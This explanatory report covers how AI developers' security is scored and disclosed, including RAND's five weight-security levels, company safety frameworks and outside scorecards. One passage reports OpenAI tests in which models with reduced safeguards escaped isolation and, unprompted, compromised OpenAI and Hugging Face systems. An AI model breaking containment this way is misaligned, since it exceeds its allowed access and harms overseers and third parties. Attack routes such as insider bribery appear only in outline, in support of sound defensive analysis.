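# Security self-assessment by AI developers: how indicators are scored, published and checked

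## What a security self-assessment measures and how it becomes a score

In a security self-assessment, an organisation judges its own security against a fixed list of requirements or indicators. US defence contractors already score themselves this way, and governments, customers and researchers now ask something similar of companies that develop artificial intelligence. California asks for a published description, the European Union for a report to its regulator, and China for numerical test results. All of these requests rely at least partly on the developer's own account of its security.

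An indicator is a defined item that represents one aspect of security and is answered with yes, no or a number. A control is a specific security measure, such as a rule that two people must approve any access to a model. The question of whether a company has that rule is an indicator. A composite score is a single number that combines several weighted indicators.

Only some of these numbers can be used in arithmetic. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes measurement from the broader activity of assessment. If 98% of authorised accounts belong to current employees and 2% to former ones, those figures mean the same thing anywhere. If an assessor places a company at "level 3", the 3 stands for a set of qualities, and nobody can sensibly average it with a 5 from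 another scheme. The guide calls this second kind of number "semi-quantitative". RAND, a US research organisation, uses such a scale to grade the protection of AI models in five security levels, ordered by the strength of attacker a developer could withstand.

### What a developer protects, and from whom

The most valuable target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a thief might run it without any of the developer's safeguards, and would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that make a known company more cautious.

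Developers also have to protect their training code, training data and internal systems, and theft is only one of the threats. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with models, sorts the threats under the three traditional headings of information security. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, and the obvious threat to it is theft of weights. Integrity means that nobody has altered the model, its data or the machines that train it, and the threat is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during development. Availability means that the service keeps running, which an attacker can threaten by flooding a data centre with traffic. According to the paper, market incentives already protect availability well and earlier work has partly addressed confidentiality, but integrity gets too little attention. If that is right, indicators that cover only theft would give a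 good score to a developer whose training data an outsider could secretly edit.

Developers also use some models in-house without releasing them. An intruder with a working staff login can use such a model without copying its weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists sabotage of the company's own AI research and unauthorised copying of weights among the harms that internal models can bring. It adds that, for outsiders, stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing one already on public sale, and may be harder.

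The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes attackers ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research, concludes that threats from states exceed what any single company can handle alone, partly because companies cannot see the classified intelligence that governments hold. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledged that the company's defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

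The model itself is a newer entry on the list. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which the company's models got round the controls meant to isolate them. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could gauge their hacking ability. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

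### Four kinds of indicator

Indicators of security fall into four broad kinds: inputs, controls in place, test results and outcomes.

An input indicator records what the developer puts in, such as the share of its budget that goes on security. Such figures are fairly easy to collect and to compare across companies. They are also a long way from the thing of interest, because a company can spend heavily and badly. (Labels vary here. Schroeder and colleagues file the budget share under "impact measures", next to fines and the cost of incidents.)

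An indicator of a control in place records whether a measure exists, or how widely it is applied. Examples are whether the developer requires two-person approval for access to weights and what percentage of its servers have current patches. Schroeder and colleagues observe that organisations never fully retire indicators of this kind, because they are the record of what exists. Their weakness is that they don't show whether a control works. A developer can truthfully answer yes on two-person approval while a dozen administrators hold standing exemptions.

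A test result closes some of that gap. A developer might hire an outside team to spend a month trying to reach the weights, then report how far the team got. The result depends heavily on the testers' skill, time and freedom of movement. Schroeder and colleagues make the same point about phishing tests, in which a company sends its own staff fake malicious emails. An unconvincing email makes the success rate look better and reveals less about how staff would treat a convincing one. AI security tests have no settled standard of difficulty yet, so a reported pass means little unless readers know what the testers tried. *AI Security Priorities* ranked specifications for top-tier break-in tests second among the most cost-effective projects in the field. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such tests, but the underlying problem is real.

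Outcome indicators record what happened, chiefly incidents. They are the closest to what the public cares about and the hardest to interpret. *Scoop*, an Axios article (Mills, 2026), reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, and treated that scale as a sign of trouble with control. The scale may well be such a sign, but a count also rises when a company improves its detection or widens its definition of an incident, and it misses thefts that nobody noticed.

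A score that carelessly combines indicators of effort and performance measures neither. A textbook example is an innovation index that adds research spending to new products. A security score that adds the share of the budget spent on security to break-in results has the same defect, because a company could raise its score by spending more without becoming any harder to break into.

### From indicators to one number

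That innovation example comes from the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook explains how to rank countries in ten steps, from defining the subject to presenting the results. Six of the tasks it describes apply most directly to AI developers.

The person or team building a score first defines what it is about, then picks indicators that fit, preferring those that should be measured over those that are already available. For an AI developer, this means first deciding whether the score covers only theft of model weights or also tampering and sabotage.

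A question like "does the company protect its weights?" is too vague to score. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split a similarly broad promise on weight security into three yes-or-no indicators: cybersecurity practices for model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company scored 1 on an indicator only if its public documents showed that it met the requirement. The researchers concede that yes-or-no scoring is reductive, though it leaves less room for a scorer's judgment. The more demanding NIST guide recommends that each measure have a formula, a target, a data source, a date and supporting evidence, and that different people collect and own the data where possible, to avoid a conflict of interest. That separation is inherently hard to achieve in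 a self-assessment.

Scoring also needs a rule for blank answers. Statisticians can estimate missing values when the gaps are random, but the OECD handbook warns that the usual methods fail when the gaps are not random, for example when rich households decline to state their income. A developer that leaves the question on insider threats blank may be doing so because the answer is embarrassing. Filling the gap with the industry average would then give the developer a higher score than a truthful answer would.

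Days, percentages and yes-or-no answers must be converted to a common scale before they can be added. A common method, min-max, gives the worst performer 0 and the best 1 (or 100), and places the rest in proportion. Suppose three developers take 2, 7 and 30 days to fix a serious flaw. Out of 100, the middle one scores (30 − 7) ÷ (30 − 2), or about 82. If the slowest had taken 90 days instead, the middle one would score about 94, even though it still took 7 days. Measuring each developer against a fixed target avoids this problem, but the choice of target is then open to dispute.

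**Weighting.** The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method is used to set them. Equal weights are a judgement too, and they can still favour one topic. If eight of ten equally weighted indicators cover networks and two cover staff, networks make up 80% of the score. Two indicators that track the same thing count it twice. Statistical techniques can derive weights from the data, but they need many more cases than indicators, and only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so the remaining option is expert opinion. In one method, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, which works best with no more than ten or twelve of them. Readers can dispute the weights only if they are published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, prints a percentage beside each indicator.

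The rule for combining indicators can matter as much as the indicators themselves. Suppose two developers are each scored on four equally weighted indicators. Developer A scores 90, 90, 90 and 10, while Developer B scores 65 on all four.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add, divide by four) | 70 | 65 | A |
| Geometric mean (multiply, take the fourth root) | about 52 | 65 | B |
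| Minimum (lowest score) | 10 | 65 | B |

These rules differ in compensability, the extent to which a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another. The arithmetic mean allows full compensation. The geometric mean allows partial compensation, which shrinks as the low score nears zero, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. The minimum allows none. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first has a geometric mean of 2.14 and the second has one of 6.

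The rule also changes what a developer gains by improving. Developer A has the money to raise one indicator by ten points. Under the arithmetic mean, its score rises to 72.5 whether it raises the 10 to 20 or one of the 90s to 100, so it will presumably do whichever is cheaper. Under the geometric mean, raising the 10 takes its score from 52 to about 62, while raising a 90 takes it to about 53. Under the minimum, its score rises only if it raises the 10.

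The builder then varies the choices to test how sensitive the ranking is to them. Suppose the indicator on which A scores 10 carries a weight *w* and the other three share the rest equally. A's arithmetic score is then 90 − 80*w*, which falls below B's 65 once *w* passes about 31%. Equal weights put *w* at 25%, so a fairly small disagreement about the indicator's importance could reverse A's lead. With the geometric mean, A falls below B once *w* passes about 15%. Rankings in real indices also change with the weights. In the handbook's running example, an index of national technology with eight indicators, South Korea comes fifth under equal weights and second under one set of weights drawn from expert comparisons.

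Some statisticians think a good set of indicators should not be combined into a total, because the weights are arbitrary. Others reply that a single figure gets attention that a table does not. The OECD handbook does not settle the dispute. According to the handbook, one drawback of composites is that they may disguise serious failings in some dimensions, which bears directly on security.

### Why the weakest point may matter most

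A country with poor schools and excellent telephones is somewhere in the middle on technology overall. An average is often less informative about security, because an attacker can choose to target the weakest area. Suppose developer A scores 90 each for network defences, encryption of stored weights and physical protection of its data centres, but 10 for control over staff access. An attacker who bribes an engineer with access to the weights avoids the first three protections. The 10 is therefore a better guide to the developer's risk of theft than the average of 70.

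This argument holds for alternative routes to the same target but is weaker for layers on a single route. If an intruder must get past a login check, then a second person's approval, then a cap on how much data can leave the network, a strict cap can make up for a weak login, and the minimum would be too harsh. The minimum also doesn't change if three scores rise from 20 to 90 while the fourth stays at 10, and it depends entirely on one indicator that the developer may have measured badly. The score could instead average the layers within each route and take the minimum across routes. This seems closer to how break-ins happen, but it requires knowing the routes, and attackers find new ones.

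### What to disclose

A developer that has chosen its indicators faces three basic choices, as does a lawmaker writing a disclosure duty (an obligation to report specified information to the public or an authority).

One choice is between public and confidential reporting. Publication lets customers, researchers and rivals compare companies, while a confidential report to a regulator can go into far more detail. Another choice is between numbers and narrative. A count such as "tens of thousands of incidents" doesn't show how bad any of them were. OpenAI's account of its escaped models explains how one incident unfolded, but readers can't compare it with another company's record. Schroeder and colleagues advise pairing numbers with narrative, so that each figure comes with the risk it indicates and the decision it calls for.

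The last choice is whether anyone checks the self-assessment. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched several options for AI. In the strictest, the developer registers its model and assesses itself, and the government assigns it a risk tier. A security plan, inspections, audits, incident reports and break-in tests by government teams follow. In the least strict, developers regulate themselves and cooperate with government as they choose. Mitch and colleagues rate the strict option high on security but poor at limiting the burden on industry, and self-regulation the reverse. These ratings are judgements from case studies and interviews, since no strict AI regime existed to measure. The reasoning still seems sound, because a company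 has a strong incentive to mark itself generously when customers can see its score and nobody checks it.

All three choices are difficult because detail that lets the public judge a developer's security can also help someone break in. The NIST guide treats an organisation's security measurements as sensitive and in need of protection, because together they amount to a collection of its vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues accept that fear of attackers may keep companies quiet about how they guard weights and watch for insiders. This makes their scores harder to interpret, since a 0 can mean a missing control or only a missing document. They also argue that companies could probably say somewhat more without weakening their security. That seems right for general facts that reveal little, such as a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, but not for details like the approvers'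 names, the software and the exemptions, which would reveal a great deal.

The conflict is sharpest for composite scores. To keep a total from misleading readers, the OECD recommends publishing every weight and breaking the total down into its parts. If developer A follows that advice, both its customers and anyone looking for an engineer to bribe learn that control over staff access is its weak point. If A publishes only the total of 70, neither group learns this. A developer can withhold the breakdown until it has fixed the fault, but then the public finds out late. It can also show the breakdown in confidence to an auditor or regulator and publish that body's conclusion, but then the public has to trust that body.

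## RAND's five security levels and the claims developers make with them

The five security levels come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on how AI companies could stop attackers from stealing or copying their models. Most general security frameworks let each organisation decide what protection it needs. RAND argued that this works less well when a theft could harm the public, because two companies can both call themselves well protected and mean very different things. With a shared scale, a government can ask a company which attackers it could withstand.

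The scale covers only the theft or copying of model weights. It leaves out tampering with training data, outages and misuse of ordinary customer accounts.

### Attackers, routes and measures

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack routes in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password or exploiting outdated software. Others need no hacking, because an attacker can bribe an engineer or get an accomplice hired. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

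The experts then estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each route against an average technology company with basic protections. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for a lone professional hacker and 4 for a crime syndicate or insider. An attempt counts as a success if it brings the attacker usefully closer to the weights, even if several steps remain.

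The table below sets out the attacker behind each level, with a count of the routes on which that attacker scores above 1.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of operation | Routes above 1 (of 38) | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 10 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 15 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
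| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | 29 | Approval by several people, restricted software for reaching the weights |
| SL4 | State hackers on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 37 | Hardware limits on data leaving storage, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 38 | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

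RAND largely used the scores to assign measures to levels. It put each defence against a route in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on that route, then adjusted the lists with its experts. Every attacker below state hackers scores 1 on nine of the routes. One is the side-channel attack, which infers secrets from a machine's timing or stray signals, so defences against it begin at SL4. The number of routes nearly doubles between SL2 and SL3, partly because SL2 doesn't count insiders as attackers, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

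The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. Most specialists would therefore understand a claim to SL2 in roughly the same way, but not a claim to SL4. RAND judged in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". Even the definition of SL5 is cautious and requires only that a developer could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority state operations.

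### Why a level is not a sum of points

The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes every measure from SL1 and SL2. They also leave very little room for strength in one area to offset weakness in another. According to RAND, further investment against malicious code does not make up for gaps in physical security or for staff who might take a bribe. A company can protect its main store of model weights very well and still lose them if an engineer keeps a second, less secure copy.

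Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attacker can try ten independent routes, and a developer has cut the chance of success to 1% on nine of them but left the tenth at 60%. A scorecard with one point per well-defended route would award 9 out of 10. The attacker's chance of succeeding on at least one route is 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.4), or about 63%. Perfect defences on the nine strong routes would only lower it to 60%. A developer that left a 5% chance of success on each of the ten routes would be safer, at 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

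In practice, an attacker usually has to combine several routes. RAND therefore asks for independent layers of security, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

A company that lacks a measure on RAND's lists may still block the same route of attack in another way. RAND describes the lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A developer could therefore support a claim to SL3 by showing that it has every listed measure, or by arguing that a crime syndicate or a malicious employee would probably fail. An auditor can check the measures fairly easily. The argument is closer to what the level means, but testing it takes skilled attackers with wide access to the company.

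### What three developers claim

Many developers now publish a safety framework, a document on how they identify and limit severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that helped to invent these frameworks, counted twelve of them. Three of the best known are Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published by Google DeepMind in April 2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect from July 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025).

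| Developer | Current position | What it recommends or requires as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its security "may commonly exceed" the levels it recommends | "Security level 2+" for models that could add severely to the harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI development; level 4 for models that could replace its AI research teams |
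| Anthropic | It "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections | Across the industry, security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research |
| OpenAI | It does not deploy models of "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Safeguards during development as well, for models of "Critical" capability |

Google and Anthropic both refer to RAND's scale, but neither framework states which RAND level the company has reached.

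Google's levels have the same numbers as RAND's, but Google explains in a footnote that they match RAND's goals and principles, not its lists of measures. Google can fairly cite RAND's own warning against treating the lists as a standard, but outsiders cannot check such a level by counting controls. "Security level 2+" is even harder to compare with RAND's levels, because RAND has no such level. Google describes it as SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, which "may include" background checks, advanced break-in tests and round-the-clock incident response.

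Google argues that stronger security would be excessive for now. It reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological or chemical weapons are unlikely to be able to steal one. It accepts that capable states might want a model that is good at hacking, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. It also weighs stronger security against the harm to innovation.

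These levels are recommendations, and Google may judge a model's security adequate without meeting them, for example because the protection matches what other companies give similar models. If every developer used that test, weak security at one would justify it at the rest. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the move to 2+ but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

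Anthropic's ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's own scale, which covers both protection of the weights and safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company put ASL-3 in place for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the same month, the company narrowed the standard's security requirements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working under a state's control, from the attackers that ASL-3 has to stop. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop a senior member of the research team, so ASL-3 appears to fall short of it on insiders.

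The company's stated reason is that it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It argues that a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, is more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. That is a reasonable estimate of likelihood, but a single engineer who sold the weights to a criminal group could also give many people access to a model without safeguards.

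In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. SL4 is among the industry recommendations, which the company says it cannot commit to unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has also stopped listing the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid", and now asks for a strong argument that particular attackers would fail. It publishes a roadmap of its own goals and grades its own progress. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the change as more honest than keeping promises that the company would not follow, but warns that competitors might treat it as an excuse to weaken their own.

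Under OpenAI's framework, security controls apply once a model reaches High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement. An internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 text, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical models. This gap became relevant in August 2026, after the incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. OpenAI tightened permissions and network access on its research systems and paused its largest planned training run of one kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It was also preparing a new version of the framework. In May it had published a separate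 document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a section on managing security risk.

### Who has checked

No outside body appears to have published a verification of any developer's security level, so the available estimates are informed guesses. In a May 2025 talk titled *Security*, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a group that works on the highest level, estimated that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. The speaker also said that no company had stated its level publicly. A later essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put the leading companies broadly at SL3.

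The two estimates are compatible if the companies made a year's progress in between. Anthropic's admission in August 2026 that it could not withstand sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers also fits security below SL4. The admission deserves some weight because a company has little to gain from exaggerating its weaknesses. None of this is a measurement, though, and an industry average could hide a large gap between the best and worst companies.

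GovAI considers Anthropic's new risk reports valuable but makes the same complaint, that they still depend largely on self-reporting. To address this, Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a report covers models that could automate AI research and the company has removed so much from it that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The board, the chief executive, another senior officer or an independent trust can decide that a report meets these conditions, and the trust can also request a review at other times. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish their disagreements.

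That is a real check on the company's reasoning but only a limited one on its security. The policy calls for reviewers who are expert in testing models for dangerous capabilities, and does not require experience in defending networks or buildings. The reviewers read a report and question its authors. Anthropic does not have to let them try to reach the weights. A third party separately reviews each year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not how well they worked.

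Both companies also respond to critics more generally by arguing that one developer's security does little if others leave similar models exposed. Google says its recommended levels will work only if the whole field adopts them. This is a fair argument about how much a company should spend on security, but it doesn't address whether the company should let someone confirm the level it already has.

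Even a verified level would go out of date. RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND defines those attackers by team size and budget. Nevo, who led the RAND study, expects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will strengthen attackers with few resources. If ten criminals with a good model can do what once took a hundred state employees, a developer at SL3 could fall below that level without changing any of its controls.

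### The Mythos Preview incident

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Fortune (2026), following a Bloomberg report, said that a handful of people in a private Discord group got access the same day, reportedly with the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) added that the group had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity, and that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

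Anthropic said it was investigating a report that outsiders had accessed the model through a contractor's systems. According to The Next Web, the company said it had no evidence that its core systems were affected or that anyone had gained access beyond the contractor's environment.

According to these accounts, the group used the model but did not copy its weights. The incident therefore doesn't refute a claim to SL3 or to the security half of ASL-3, both of which concern theft of the weights. The difference matters because Anthropic can cut off an account but cannot recall a stolen file.

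The incident does bear on whether such claims cover enough. Anthropic had restricted the model because of what people might do with it, and for that purpose a working login is nearly as useful as the weights while it lasts. The people involved were hobbyists in a chat group, far less capable than the attackers SL3 is supposed to stop, but one of them already had a way in. RAND lists insiders and vendors among the routes to the weights, and at SL3 it expects a developer's suppliers to be about as secure as the developer. If the contractor's systems fell short of that, the same weakness could also help someone steal the weights. The group had used the model for about two weeks when Bloomberg published its story, and if nobody at Anthropic or the contractor had noticed by then, monitoring of contractors' accounts was poor.

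### Turning levels into requirements

Assessors already know how to check parts of RAND's scale, because those parts come from existing standards. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, the US rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information, and SL4 includes the strictest federal requirements for cloud services. The AI-specific measures have no comparable history of testing, and RAND's experts were unsure how well many of them work.

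Most of the later effort has gone into SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force wants US companies to be able to switch to that level within three to six months of deciding to. A shielded data centre takes longer than that to build, so the slow work has to be done first. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore starts with facilities, hardware and staff, and is meant to protect against the strongest states by 2028 or 2029. It is an overlay, a selection of 43 controls in ten families adapted from NIST's general catalogue for government systems.

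This makes SL5 much easier to assess. An assessor can inspect a building or a hardware contract and record whether it meets a written control, whereas whether a developer "could plausibly stop a top-priority state operation" is open to argument. But the first version covers only what companies must plan years ahead, so a developer that satisfied all 43 controls would have the groundwork for SL5 but not the rest. RAND's later study of compliance regimes also found that security requirements are not enough without capable institutions, verification and enforcement.

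Isolation remains the hardest requirement to combine with a commercial product, because customers reach models over the internet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes running models in strictly separated compartments joined by data diodes, which let information flow only one way. RAND says that operators could build this design today with proven technology. Such centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would protect their own copies of a model well, but if a company also served the same weights to the public from an ordinary data centre, the copy there would be less secure.

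*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the method behind these levels to the techniques and know-how that make models better, and arrives at 44 attack routes and five levels of its own. Stealing weights requires moving an enormous file, which gives the developer a chance to notice, whereas an insight can be passed on in a few lines of code or a short conversation. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the secrets their work requires. At the top two levels, this could involve isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work, which would disrupt a research company far more than a limit on file transfers.

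## Scorecards that outsiders build from company disclosures

Outsiders cannot inspect a developer's security controls, but they can score what it publishes about them. Three groups have done this across much of the industry. Their scores measure disclosure, so a developer's actual security can only be inferred from them. The strength of that inference depends on what each group asked and how it counted the answers.

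In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. Seven signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. One commitment covers the security of model weights, and another covers rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. The White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024.

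*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores a narrower set of documents, the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers. The developers published these frameworks after sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to manage severe risks from their models. The study's 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

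The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope, covering topics from benchmark results to military contracts. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts read the evidence on nine companies and graded each company from A+ to F.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
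|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Evidence | Companies' own publications to December 2024 | Safety frameworks only | Public material and a company survey, to 3 June 2026 |
| Items | 30 indicators, yes or no | 65 criteria, 0 to 100% | 37 indicators in six domains |
| Method of combining | Every indicator counts equally | Weighted averages within four equal dimensions | Average of the experts' grades |
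| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

Anthropic scored 80% on the White House commitments, 34% on its safety framework and C+ on the index. The two percentages differ mostly because the studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had documented what it promised, whereas Stelling and colleagues compared the company's framework with what a nuclear operator might write, a benchmark they call aspirational.

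### What the scorecards ask about security

Three indicators came from the White House commitment on model weights. The scorers accepted only evidence specific to AI models, so many ordinary corporate security measures did not count.

| Indicator | What the company had to show | Companies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity practices for model weights | Controls around the weights themselves; general cloud security did not count | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
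| Insider threat detection programme | A programme covering its models or AI services | Anthropic |
| Limits on access to the weights | Access only for authorised staff whose role requires it; limits on data or code did not count | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

OpenAI met the indicator on access by describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. Salesforce sells insider threat detection but scored 0 on the indicator for it, because it had published nothing showing that it applied such a programme to its own AI systems.

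Two more indicators cover bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The average score on these was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. The low scores are odd because a bounty programme needs publicity to attract many reports.

Stelling and colleagues score security in two parts of their rubric. The first covers how well a developer says it must protect its weights as its models become more capable, and the second covers what it will do to achieve that protection. The two scores often differ. Meta scored 75% for its stated targets, which limit access to a small number of experts at the highest risk level, but only 10% for its security measures. OpenAI scored 10% for its targets, because it declined to state what level of protection would be enough, and 40% for its measures.

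G42's framework scored highest of the twelve on targets, at 90%. It ties detailed security measures to capability levels, one of which requires that even a state-sponsored group be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. Amazon scored highest on measures, at 74%. It described its security infrastructure over almost three pages and named the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft scored 49% and Anthropic 40%. Naver, a South Korean company, and xAI scored zero. xAI stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

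Numerical targets were rarer still. Google DeepMind scored 50% on this criterion because its framework cites RAND's security levels, and only one other developer scored above zero. Google DeepMind's score looks generous, because a RAND level is a ranked label, which would be semi-quantitative under the NIST guide, and Google only recommends the levels it cites.

The index has no indicator named for the protection of model weights. The closest indicators are one on bug bounties and one called "Risk Treatment", which covers the measures in a company's safety framework. The company survey has 34 questions in four groups, none of which is about security. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing, which can expose security failures but does not prevent theft. Readers can therefore learn little from a company's overall grade about how hard its model would be to steal.

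### How the points add up

Wang and colleagues give two different averages for weight security. The average is 17% in the abstract, and in the abstract of the October 2025 conference version, but 22.9% in the results section of the latest version. Both are based on the same 48 possible points, one for each of three indicators at 16 companies. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google one each, for a total of 8 points, or 16.7%.

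Palantir, a data analysis company, accounts for the rest of the gap. The scorers gave it all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it does not develop frontier models. That brings the total to 11 of 48, or 22.9%. The results section still lists eleven companies with a score of zero and none with full marks, which is correct only if Palantir's default points are left out. The 17% is therefore the better figure for what companies had disclosed. Leaving Palantir out altogether gives 8 of 45, or about 18%.

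Because every indicator counts equally, a commitment that the White House worded at length counts for more than a short one. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of a company's total, while weight security makes up 10%. Meta scored 67% overall despite scoring zero on weight security. Google leads Microsoft by 77% to 73% under this method, but Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% if each of the eight commitments counts equally.

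Stelling and colleagues score each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because the scorers wanted to distinguish a framework that barely mentions a topic from one that ignores it. Each of the four dimensions (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process) counts for a quarter of the total. Security measures are only one part of the treatment dimension, so they have little influence on the overall score. Amazon, for example, scored 74% on security measures but 18% overall.

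Readers can work out the weights within a set of measures from the published results. For safeguards against misuse, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 50% for describing their measures, 25% for proving that the measures suffice, and 40% overall. Description must therefore have a weight of 60% and proof 40%, since 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40. The same weights fit the security scores. Amazon scored 50% for proof and 74% overall, which implies 90% for description, one of the permitted scores.

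That split leaves no separate share for checks by outsiders, which the study also scores. For some criteria, though, the study uses the higher score from two routes, so strong outside verification can presumably replace the other two scores. No developer was close to benefiting from this, since the highest scores for outside verification of security were 25%, for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic mentioned planned audits but did not make them mandatory. OpenAI required audits for models of High capability but gave no detail for Critical ones.

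The wide steps in the middle of the scale make these results sensitive to a single judgement. Anthropic's total of 40% for security measures implies a score of 50% for description, which the rubric defines as "moderately addressed". If the scorer had judged the topic only "partially addressed", the description score would have been 25% and the total also 25%. A description score one step higher would have raised the total to 55%, ahead of Microsoft.

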